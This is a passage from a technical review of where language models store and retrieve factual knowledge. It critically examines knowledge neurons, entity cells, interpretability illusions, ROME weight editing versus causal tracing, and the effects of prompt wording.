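They also say it is unclear whether a model uses the deeper layers for this purpose in an ordinary run, or whether this ability is a remnant of training. The same uncertainty applies to some extent to the primary paths, because isolate shows what a model can do when researchers feed it a particular route. A more direct test would remove a primary path's layers at the subject in an otherwise clean run and measure whether deeper layers at the same tokens contribute more.

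## Whether single neurons carry facts or entities

Each layer on a computation path contains thousands of neurons, but the prediction of a given fact might still depend mostly on a few of them. Researchers have looked for such neurons since at least 2021. They have found neurons that influence predictions of individual facts and, more recently, neurons that seem to represent individual people and places. But a detailed attempt to explain predictions of one kind of fact in terms of individual neurons mostly failed.

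### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, proposed that a handful of MLP neurons express each fact. They studied BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is __". To score a neuron at the blank, they raised its activation from zero to its normal value $\bar{w}$ and added up the gradient of the right answer's probability $P$ along the way:

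$$\text{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so the score equals the probability lost when a researcher sets that one neuron to zero. The method therefore has the weaknesses of any single-site removal, such as missing neurons that can replace each other.

For each wording of a fact, Dai and colleagues kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the maximum, then discarded those kept for too few wordings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, out of 36,864, mostly in the top layers. They adjusted the required share of wordings until the average for each relation was between two and five, so the small number is not itself a finding.

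Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the right answer's probability by 29% on average, so a probability of 0.80 would fall to 0.57. Doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Setting neurons chosen only for their high activation to zero lowered it by just 1.5%. The method therefore finds influential neurons, but the right answer keeps most of its probability without them. Some knowledge neurons also seem to be tied to a relation more than to a particular fact, since two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of them on average, compared with 0.09 for facts with different relations.

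*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, the search found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that", and another for the plural "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made other plural words such as "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, although that word can also come before a singular noun ("scattered rioting") and is just more common before plurals. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that the neurons track which words tend to occur together. Editing the neurons changed the model's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2% of cases. The paper also cites an evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new fact between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

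"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" concludes that MLP neurons store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. This is partly a dispute about the word "knowledge", since a pattern that makes "Dublin" follow "The capital of Ireland is" may be all that recall is in BERT. The paper's experimental objection is harder to answer. The search finds a few influential neurons for grammar as readily as for facts, and in both cases the rest of the model often determines the prediction.

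### Why facts might share neurons

A model may store more facts than it has neurons, in which case each fact cannot have its own neuron. A layer with four neurons can distinguish four facts if each activates a different neuron, or six if each activates a different pair. A layer with 3,072 neurons has about 4.7 million pairs. If every pair represents a fact, each neuron takes part in 3,071 facts, so one neuron is not enough to identify which fact the model is using, and removing it slightly damages all of them.

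This arrangement is an example of superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with others. A high-dimensional space has room for many such directions. In 768 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.04 in magnitude, where 0 means perpendicular.

Features that share neurons interfere if they are active together, but this is mostly not a problem for facts. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fact Finding* that a model never has to supply the sports of Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth at the same token, so the two facts can safely share neurons. A fact stored this way involves many neurons but is represented by a single direction in their activation space.

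### The athlete study

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to work out how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. Their prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", preceded by an example about golf. They started with a larger set of baseball, basketball and American football players, and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%. They acknowledge that some of the model's correct answers may be lucky guesses.

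Athletes are a good test because a single word of a name is often not enough. "Adam Smith" shares a word with both "Adam Driver" and "Will Smith", so the model has to combine the words before it can look anything up. The researchers found three stages:

1. Attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the words of the name at its last token.
2. The MLPs in layers 2 to 6 turn the gathered name into a representation of the athlete that includes the sport.
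3. Attention heads, above all one in layer 16, pass the sport on to the final token.

To test this account, they replaced parts of the model with simpler ones and counted how often the simplified version still gave the right sport:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full model | 100% |
| A simple classifier, built from one head's weights, replaces everything from layer 16 up | 98% |
| The same, without the text before the name and with average attention outputs from layer 2 up | up to 94% |
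| The same, reading the sport after the layer-6 MLP | 85% |

If the three sports were equally common, guessing would be right a third of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that five MLPs at a single token do most of the lookup, at least for this relation.

The attempt stalled inside those five MLPs, which contain 51,200 neurons. The researchers tested and ruled out the simplest hypothesis, that individual neurons each detect a combination of name tokens and directly output the known facts about that athlete. They concluded that the lookup was "not localisable to specific neurons or even a single layer". The five layers also didn't seem to be doing the same job in parallel, since cutting the connections between them broke the lookup. Nanda later described the results as fairly negative and took them as a reason to pursue other approaches to interpretability.

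The researchers acknowledge that failing to find readable neurons doesn't prove there are none. They also studied only one attribute, with three possible values, in one model. A model might spread its representations of most athletes across many neurons but have dedicated neurons for a few very famous ones.

### Entity cells

The strongest recent evidence that single neurons carry entities concerns famous ones. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to one person, place or thing. The title refers to the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. Yona and colleagues varied which attribute of an entity the prompt mentions, for example "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", whereas Dai and colleagues varied the wording of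 a single fact.

They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name and standardised it with the mean and standard deviation from 399 generic prompts. If $z$ is the standardised activation, the neuron's stability score over the prompts about an entity is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + 10^{-6}}$$

The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell. Yona and colleagues identified candidate cells for 200 popular entities in seven models, but most of their results are for Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and about 530,000 MLP neurons. In that model, 99% of the candidate cells were in layers 0–5, which contain 21% of the neurons.

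The score heavily favors neurons whose activations are similar across prompts, and each entity had only two prompts. A neuron with activations of 10 and 12 has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A neuron with activations of 1.000 and 1.001 scores about 2,000, although it barely responds to the name. Some such coincidences are likely among 530,000 neurons, but they can't explain most of the cells. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights differ somewhat, had the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and a coincidence that close would probably disappear when the weights changed.

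The score may also favour early layers. In those layers, little information from the preceding words has reached the end of the name, so all neurons vary less between prompts and the score's denominator is smaller. This could produce some of the concentration in layers 0–5 even if those neurons had no special role. None of the 16 published cells in layer 0 passed the researchers' later checks. This would fit that explanation, but the checks also took a cell's layer into account.

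### Suppressing a cell

To test whether the model uses these cells, Yona and colleagues multiplied a cell's activation by a factor $\alpha$, lowered from 1 to −3. They measured how well the model still recalled facts about the entity, on a scale where the intact model scores 1, with the model's results for unfamiliar names as a baseline. When they suppressed Barack Obama's cell at $\alpha = -3$, his score fell to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a similar test, which required suppression to substantially harm recall of the entity without disrupting the model in general.

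The selectivity is striking, but a factor of −3 does much more than remove the neuron. Suppose the neuron normally adds $a\,c$ to the residual stream, where $a$ is its activation and $c$ its fixed output vector. The intervention changes this contribution by

$$\alpha a\,c - a\,c = (\alpha - 1)\,a\,c$$

Silencing the neuron ($\alpha = 0$) removes $a\,c$, while $\alpha = -3$ removes four times as much. If three neurons each add the same vector with strength 1, silencing one leaves a total of 2, which may be enough for recall. Setting it to −3 times its normal value leaves −1, which reverses the signal. The suppression test could therefore succeed even when the neuron is redundant. It shows that the neuron's output direction matters to recall of this entity, but not that the neuron itself is necessary.

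A few pairs of entities also share a cell: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the name, so these cells may detect a word instead of an entity. This can't be the whole explanation, because Mexico and New Mexico have different cells. Yona and colleagues also found that most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell. The acronym and full name of the FBI shared a cell too, as did "Paris" in several scripts. Still, a control such as Trump can't show how narrowly the Obama cell is tuned. Related entities, or other people named Obama, would be a stricter test.

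### Activating a cell

Yona and colleagues then tried the reverse, which was to make the model answer questions about someone the prompt doesn't name. They replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and set the activations at X to an average over entities. Then they set the cell to

$$m + s\,(v - m)$$

where $m$ is the cell's value in that average, $v$ is its value when the prompt names the entity, and $s$ is the strength of the intervention. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

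There were 262 questions about the 131 entities that had passed the suppression test. With the name present, the model answered 109 of them correctly by this standard. Activating the correct cell recovered 69 of those 109 answers (63.3%), while the average alone and another entity's cell each recovered 2 (1.8%). Activating several of an entity's top cells instead of one hardly helped, raising the number of successful entities from 41 to 42 out of 79.

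The researchers chose the best strength for each entity from nine values between 1 and 200, which they acknowledge may make the results too optimistic. If each strength had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed about 15% of the time, so trying several strengths is unlikely to explain the 63.3%. More seriously, any strength above 1 pushes the cell beyond its normal activation for that entity. At 200, its activation is 200 times as far from the average as it is when the prompt contains the name. If the model gives the right answer only at strengths above 1, the result shows that it can get the answer from the cell's output, but not that it normally does.

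Top-five scoring is also generous. If a cell made every word connected with Obama more likely, "Michelle" might reach the top five even if the model hadn't identified her as his spouse. The control with another entity's cell doesn't rule this out, but a test that asked many different questions about each entity and checked that the answer changes with the relation would.

The results were much weaker in other model families:

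| Model | Passed suppression, of 200 | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in the most favourable model, only 75 of 200 popular entities passed both tests, and in Llama and Mistral only 5 did. Outside the Qwen family, the top cells were also less concentrated in early layers, and in OLMo suppressing a cell harmed the control entity too. Qwen3-8B's top cells were concentrated in early layers, as in Qwen2.5-7B, but the causal evidence was weaker. Yona and colleagues describe entity cells as "reproducible but model-dependent", which seems fair. The data don't support the idea that transformers in general assign a neuron to each famous entity.

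### Storing facts or giving access to them

An entity cell for Obama adds the same vector $c$, in varying amounts, whether the prompt is about his spouse or his birthplace, so later components have to produce the different answers. The vector may only identify Obama, with later MLPs supplying the facts, or it may already contain many of his attributes in superposition, with later attention heads extracting the relevant one.

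Yona and colleagues favour the view that the cells identify entities. They compare the cells to a vocabulary of entities, which directs the model towards a representation of the right entity, from which it can retrieve facts stored elsewhere. Evidence from other models mostly supports this view. Restoring a low layer in GPT-2 XL brought the answer back only if later MLPs could respond, and in the athlete study the sport became readable gradually over several MLPs. To test this in Qwen2.5-7B, a researcher could activate a cell while fixing the later MLPs at that token to the values they had when the cell was not activated. If the answer still appeared, the cell's own output would probably contain the fact.

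If the cells only give access to facts, recall could still be spread out. The model could recognise Obama through one neuron and then use many layers to retrieve his birthplace. The cells also wouldn't contradict the athlete study, which looked for neurons that output the facts themselves. But their practical use would be limited. Someone could suppress the Obama cell to block most of what the model recalls about him, but couldn't use it to correct only his birthplace.

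### Interventions that work through a dormant pathway

Even a clean and selective intervention can mislead about how the model normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this for patches that change an activation along only one direction. To patch from prompt A into prompt B along a unit vector $v$, a researcher computes

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

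Their toy network takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which always equals $x$. Only the third value passes $x$ to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it weren't always zero.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 3 along the direction halfway between the first two values, $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, changes the hidden values from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3). The output becomes $2 \times 1 + 3 = 5$, exactly what an input of 5 produces, although neither of the changed values plays any role in the normal computation. The two inputs differ in the first value, which the output ignores, and patching along $v$ carries part of that difference into the second value, which is normally 0 but would affect the output if it were not. Patching either value alone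 would have left the output at 3.

In GPT-2 small, each MLP maps 3,072 neurons to 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on later layers. On the name-completion task, Makelov and colleagues searched the layer-8 MLP for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name. Patching along the best one reduced the logit difference by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that later layers ignore, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's preference for the right name. Patching along directions found this way could also make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the ignored part or patched the whole MLP.

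Small datasets make such false successes easier to find. With 20 prompts, the ignored parts of the activations will almost certainly be linearly independent, so some ignored direction will have the required value on each prompt. Makelov and colleagues found that overfitting was a concern when they ran the search with only a few names. Using more prompts makes overfitting harder but doesn't rule out false successes, since their misleading direction also worked on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

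Researchers dispute whether "illusion" is the right word. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the definition, and that the practical examples are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues partly agree, conceding that the misleading direction in their toy network becomes the meaningful one in different coordinates, and that an MLP might contain two signals that normally cancel. Whichever word is used, if patching along one direction works but patching the whole component doesn't, the first result is poor evidence that the component normally matters.

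Entity cells are less vulnerable than directions found by such a search. Yona and colleagues chose them from a fixed list of neurons instead of a continuous range of directions, and selected them for their steady response to a name, without using the answers. The cells also respond in ordinary runs, so they aren't dormant in the simplest sense. But other neurons in the same layer might normally cancel a cell's output, in which case activating the cell alone would have an effect that never occurs when the prompt contains the name.

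The controls only partly address this possibility. Activating another entity's cell shows that a strong signal at X isn't enough, but a cell whose output normally cancels could still point to the right entity. The suppression test is more relevant, because silencing a pathway that contributes nothing to an ordinary run would change nothing. But that argument doesn't apply to reversing a cell at three times its normal strength, which could do damage even if the cell's usual output cancels.

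The most useful further tests would therefore be milder than the published ones. A researcher could set $\alpha$ to 0, activate the cell at its natural strength ($s = 1$), and check that copying the layer's whole MLP output restores at least as much as the single cell does. Keeping later neurons within their usual ranges, as Liu and Chen did, would also help.

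## Whether the place where a fact can be changed is the place where it is used

The interventions described so far mostly change activations, so their effects end with the run. Researchers can also edit a model's weights, which changes its answers permanently, and they have often treated a successful edit as evidence of where the model stores a fact. The argument runs as follows:

1. Causal tracing finds a site where restoring clean activations brings the right answer back.
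2. Changing the weights at that site changes the answer, even when the question is reworded, and leaves other facts alone.
3. Therefore, the site stored the fact.

The conclusion also requires the premise that the edit would have failed, or worked less well, at other sites. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this premise in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found little support for it.

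### How ROME rewrites a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is the method that Meng and colleagues built on their causal tracing results. It treats $W$, the second weight matrix of one MLP (written $W_{proj}$ earlier), as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $k$ is the list of neuron activations at the last subject token, and the value $Wk$ is what the MLP adds to the residual stream there. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, a researcher takes three steps:

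1. Average the neuron activations at the last subject token over 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle". This gives the key $k_*$.
2. Search for a vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when it replaces the MLP's output at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to what they were.
3. Change the matrix so that the key $k_*$ produces the value $v_*$:

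$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys usually occur, and including it keeps the change to the values of those keys small. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives $Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as intended.

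Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model preferred the new object to the old one nearly 100% of the time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was paraphrased. For similar subjects whose answers should not change, it preferred the right object 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Fine-tuning one layer, which means training its weights further on the new fact, also changed nearly every edited fact but lowered the score for similar subjects to 40.4%.

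"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" then tested ROME at other layers and tokens. Edits worked best at the last subject token, and generalised best to paraphrases at layer 18, close to the peak of the average causal trace. The paper took this as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts.

The formula gives a reason for doubt, because the old output $Wk_*$ cancels out, and the search for $v_*$ also replaces that output. If the layer had contributed nothing about the Space Needle, the edit would still make it produce $v_*$. A successful edit therefore shows that the rest of the model responds to a suitable vector inserted at that point, but gives little evidence of what the layer contained before.

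### Comparing edits and traces fact by fact

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, which can agree even if the best layer for editing a given fact is unrelated to that fact's trace. Hase and colleagues compared editing and tracing results for each fact separately, using 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. For each layer, they restored the MLP outputs in a window of five layers and took the largest recovered share at any token. For many facts, this share peaked outside layers 4–9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit in this model. Some of these peaks were in layers 1–3 and others in layers 16–20.

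They then applied ROME at nine layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28) and measured success with a rewrite score:

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{new object}) - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new object})}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(\text{new object})}$$

An edit that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 98%. The average score was 99% at layer 6, the default for GPT-J, and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

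If editing worked by overwriting a stored fact, facts with a large tracing effect at layer 6 should be easier to edit there. The correlation was instead slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also tested how much of the variance in the rewrite score they could predict:

| Predictor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Edit layer | 94.7% |
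| Both | 94.8% |

Once the layer is known, the tracing effect adds only 0.1 percentage points. However, the 94.7% mostly reflects the failure at the last layer. The reported errors imply a total variance of about 0.10. If eight layers scored 0.98 and the last scored 0, that difference alone would give a variance of

$$\tfrac{1}{9}\cdot\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot 0.98^2 \approx 0.095$$

The other layers' scores are so close to the maximum that there is little variation for tracing to predict. The near-zero correlations are therefore weaker evidence than the high scores, which show directly that edits succeed at almost every layer.

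Tracing still explained little of the variance in other measures, though they left more for it to explain. It raised the explained variance in paraphrase success from 27.9% to 30.3%. Its relation to an overall score that also counted unwanted changes to similar subjects was somewhat negative at most layers.

Tracing added only 0.2 points even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues checked these facts separately to address the objection that facts are spread so widely that every edit hits part of them. Their conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, when they measured effects only at the last subject token, and when they located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

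### Edits that resemble tracing more closely

Inserting a new fact may be a different task from finding an old one. Hase and colleagues therefore varied the goal of the edit and used four methods: ROME, MEMIT (which spreads the change over several layers), and fine-tuning of one layer or five. One of their examples is the fact that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain. The last column gives the largest increase in explained variance that tracing gave with any of the four methods.

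| Variant | Goal of the edit | Largest gain from tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the noised prompt produced | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" although the subject is noised | 3.2 points |

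Fact forcing, like causal tracing, starts from a noised subject and aims to recover the right answer. Some relation between tracing and editing returned here, though mainly with fine-tuning. Tracing added 2.7 points with one-layer fine-tuning and 3.2 with five-layer fine-tuning, but only 0.3 with ROME and 0.9 with MEMIT. Hase and colleagues attribute the relation to the noised subject, since changing the target or the direction of the edit made little difference. Even for fact forcing, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

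This variant has little practical use. Erasure matters more, and there tracing was almost no help in choosing a layer.

### What a successful edit can show

These results mean that a successful edit at a location is not evidence that the model uses that location to recall the fact, but they do not show that causal tracing is wrong. Tracing tests where activations carry information that the model can use for an answer, while editing tests where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the role of the last subject token, where ROME also works better on average than at other tokens.

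Being able to change a fact at many layers also doesn't show that the fact is stored in many layers. Suppose the fact is stored only in layer 15, which adds 6 to the logit of "Seattle". An edit at either layer 5 or layer 20 that adds 10 to the logit of "Paris" could still change the answer.

Some of the mismatch may also come from unstable traces. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring edits, causal tracing located the fact of where the Eiffel Tower is at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the prompt's wording. These are illustrative cases, not a systematic test. But if a trace depends this much on wording, it will correlate poorly with the best layer to edit.

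The relation between tracing effects and editing success also differs between models. For the masked diffusion model LLaDA, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports a correlation of 0.98 between the average tracing effect and editing success across layers. For Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already fallen. The close match between averages in the 2022 work may therefore be partly due to the choice of model.

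Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested more directly whether successful edits show where a model uses information, though they studied truthfulness instead of individual facts. Following an earlier method, they used probes to find the 16 of Alpaca-7B's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the 16 selected heads have a special role in truthfulness.

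The difference largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible intervention for each set of heads. Random sets were often as good as the chosen set, and both worked nearly as well as fine-tuning across all the attention layers. They then tried 24 heads one at a time and found five that each worked as well as the full fine-tuning. The probes had not picked out any of these five.

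So a weak editing method can make one site look uniquely important when a stronger method would succeed at many. This could also explain ROME's advantage at certain layers. But truthfulness is a general tendency, and a single fact, such as the Space Needle's location, might behave differently.

### Why edits work away from the traced site

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to one layer can override information from other layers. The model accumulates information about the subject over many layers, so a strong enough signal at one layer could outweigh what the others add. They summarise the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

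This is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture that the middle MLPs are interchangeable. Hase and colleagues question that conjecture, citing evidence that reordering the layers does great damage, whereas Meng and colleagues cited evidence that it does little.

An edit can also override a fact without using the model's normal pathway. Makelov and colleagues show that patching an MLP's activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of its weights. They also found misleading patches that work by activating a normally dormant pathway, so a rank-one edit can work this way too. Such an edit can succeed whether or not the fact was stored in the weights it changes.

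This explanation is especially plausible for late layers. An edit to the MLP at layer 25 of GPT-J can affect the final token only through attention in the last three layers, yet these edits scored above 96%. The search for $v_*$ can return any vector that produces the new object, even one the model would not normally use. How often ROME edits work this way is less clear.

Hochman and colleagues connect the mismatch to their computation paths. They argue that if the subject's representation has to pass through several transformations before the model can answer, an edit may succeed because it interrupts one of them, wherever the fact is stored. This explanation fits edits at early and middle layers better than late edits, because the primary paths in their two models ended at about layers 5 and 8 on average.

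Their knockout results suggest that late edits can work for a simpler reason, which is that the final token still depends on the subject's representation after the end of the path. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could edit the same fact once at a layer on its path and once at a layer the path skips. If edits work because they interrupt a necessary stage, the edit at the skipped layer should be less successful.

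### Editing entities and editing relations

A fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, and one might expect a successful edit to change the whole fact. *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared edits that targeted the entity with edits that targeted the relation, and scored each edited model on both kinds of knowledge. The table shows how often ROME produced the intended result.

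| Model | Target of the edit | Success on entity knowledge | Success on relation knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | Entity | 99.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-J | Entity | 100.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | Relation | 27.9% | 100.0% |
| GPT-J | Relation | 31.0% | 100.0% |

Entity edits mostly carried over to relation knowledge, but relation edits did not carry over to entity knowledge. Wei and colleagues also repeated causal tracing on 1,207 statements, adding noise to the relation's tokens instead of the subject's. The sites with strong effects now included attention in the middle layers. The researchers concluded that models store entity and relation knowledge separately.

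The large asymmetry doesn't establish that the model stores the two parts of a fact in different places. Restoration finds sites that process whatever the researcher has corrupted, so adding noise to the relation should identify different sites even if the model stores each fact as a unit. The editing scores are also hard to interpret, because the paper gives one formula for both kinds of edit and doesn't explain how their prompts and targets differ. And if a successful edit doesn't show where a fact was stored, an edit that fails to carry over doesn't show separate storage either.

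The results do show that an edit may change less than the fact as a person understands it. Meng and colleagues had already noted a similar limit in 2022. Changing how the model completes "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" does not change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", which requires a second edit.

### Facts a model has learned but cannot retrieve

All these experiments judge what a model has stored by what it answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, show how misleading that can be. They fine-tuned small models on invented facts, so that they controlled both what a model had learned and how it had encountered each fact. The main experiments used Pythia-410M and had two stages:

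1. One model saw 1,000 invented countries and capitals only in statements such as "The capital of A is B." Another saw the same facts in five forms, including questions and "Capital of A: B."
2. Both models then received identical training on 1,000 new facts, all in statements.

When Jang and colleagues prompted the models with "The capital of X is", both gave the right new capital more than 99% of the time. With "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the five-form model was right 97.7% of the time and the statement-only model 0.0%. Training the statement-only model on the new facts four times as long did not help. Because both models had learned the new facts equally well by the available measures, the difference must come from how they retrieve them.

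To find out what was missing, the researchers replaced the statement-only model's residual stream at the final token of the list prompt "- Capital of X:". The table gives the results at layer 4.

| What they put at the final token | Right answers |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 0.0% |
| State from the statement prompt about the same country | 96.3% |
| State from the statement prompt about a different country | 95.1% |
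| State from a prompt about currency | 94.6% |
| State from "The weather today is" | 73.4% |
| Random vector of the same length | 0.0% |

The reverse replacement worked too. Putting the list prompt's state into the statement prompt lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 2.3%.

The most informative result comes from inserting a state from a prompt about a different country, Z. That state contains nothing about the capital of X, yet inserting it makes the model answer with the capital of X. The state seems to enable retrieval, while the information about X comes from elsewhere in the prompt. A site can therefore pass a restoration test almost perfectly without containing any of the fact. Causal tracing as Meng and colleagues ran it cannot detect this, because they always restored activations from the same fact. Restoring activations from other facts as well would help to distinguish sites that contain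 the answer from sites that only help the model reach it.

Replacing the state at the last token of the country's name had no effect at any of the seven depths tested. Both prompts name the same country after similar words, so the state there is probably almost the same in both, and the token may still matter for recall. The experiment shows what separates successful from failed retrieval, but not which weights store the capitals.

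The results also mean that an erased fact may still be in the weights even if it no longer appears in answers to one form of question.

However, retrieval depends partly on storage, because the model's state while it learns a fact affects which prompts can later retrieve it. In a further experiment, during the second stage of training, Jang and colleagues shifted the state at the end of each prompt towards the states that other forms of request produce. They kept the training sentences the same and removed the shift before testing. Accuracy on "The capital of X:", a prompt they had not used to compute the shift, rose from 2.4% to 94.3%, compared with 10.0% after random shifts.

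The models were small, and each was trained on every new fact only about eleven times, in nearly identical sentences. Recall may depend less on the form of the prompt when a fact appears in many forms during ordinary training. The effect was already weaker in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the statement-only model answered 60.3% of the list prompts correctly, and the reverse replacement lowered accuracy on statement prompts only to 55.0%.

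## How much the answer varies between wordings and facts

In Jang and colleagues' experiments, changing the wording determined whether a model could retrieve a capital. Wording may also affect which sites the model depends on, and different facts may depend on different sites. Most tracing results are averages over many prompts, so how well they apply to a single fact depends on how much the prompts differ.

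### What an average over prompts estimates

Suppose a researcher restores one site and measures the rise in the right answer's probability. The rise $S$ depends on the fact $f$, the wording $w$ and the corruption $c$, which could be one draw of noise or one swapped subject. A general claim about the site concerns the mean over all the prompts and corruptions that the claim covers:

$$\mu = \mathbb{E}_{f,w,c}\,[S(f,w,c)]$$

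The average over a sample of prompts estimates $\mu$. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, apply the same framework to connections between components. They conclude that a component's importance varies with the input and the corruption.

An average can be precise even if individual facts vary widely. Meng and colleagues calculated 95% confidence intervals for their average traces over 1,000 facts, and both the early and late peaks stood clearly above the other sites. But adding prompts narrows these intervals, however different the prompts are. If each fact used a different layer, as in the earlier example of ten facts, adding facts would only make the flat average more precise.

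The average may also combine different ways of reaching the right answer. A model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" may have learned where she was born, or it may be relying on her Swedish-sounding name. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), which gives this example, sorts prompts into exact recall, heuristics, guesswork and generic language modelling, and traces each group separately. The middle MLPs mattered most for exact recall and generic text, while late MLPs at the final token were critical for heuristics and guesses. An average over a mixed set therefore depends on the proportion of each kind of prompt. Meng and colleagues selected facts by whether GPT-2 XL named the right object, so their set may include some lucky guesses.

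Recovered shares involve a further choice, because there are two ways to average a ratio. Suppose corruption lowers the answer's probability by 0.60 for one fact and 0.02 for another, and restoring a site raises it by 0.30 and 0.05. The shares are 0.5 and 2.5, and their mean is 1.5. Dividing the total rise by the total loss gives 0.35/0.62, or 0.56. The first method counts both facts equally, but the second fact dominates the result even though corruption hardly affected it. Meng and colleagues averaged the rise and the loss separately before dividing, so the shares for GPT-2 XL use the second method.

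### The best window for each fact

Meng and colleagues reported two maxima for restoring ten layers at a time. The first is the highest average across facts at any one place (a token position and a window of layers). The second is the average when the best place is chosen separately for each fact. The probability of the right answer was 8.47% in the corrupted runs and 27.0% in the clean runs.

| What they restored | Best fixed place | Best place for each fact |
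|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 15.0% | 23.6% |
| Attention outputs | 16.5% | 19.4% |

Choosing the window of MLPs separately for each fact raised the recovered share from 35% to 82%. So for most facts, some window nearly undid the corruption, but no single window did this for all of them.

One explanation is that facts really differ in which MLPs matter. Another is chance, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be one that noise has pushed up. If $S_j$ is the effect of window $j$, then

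$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_j S_j\big] \;\ge\; \max_j \mathbb{E}[S_j]$$

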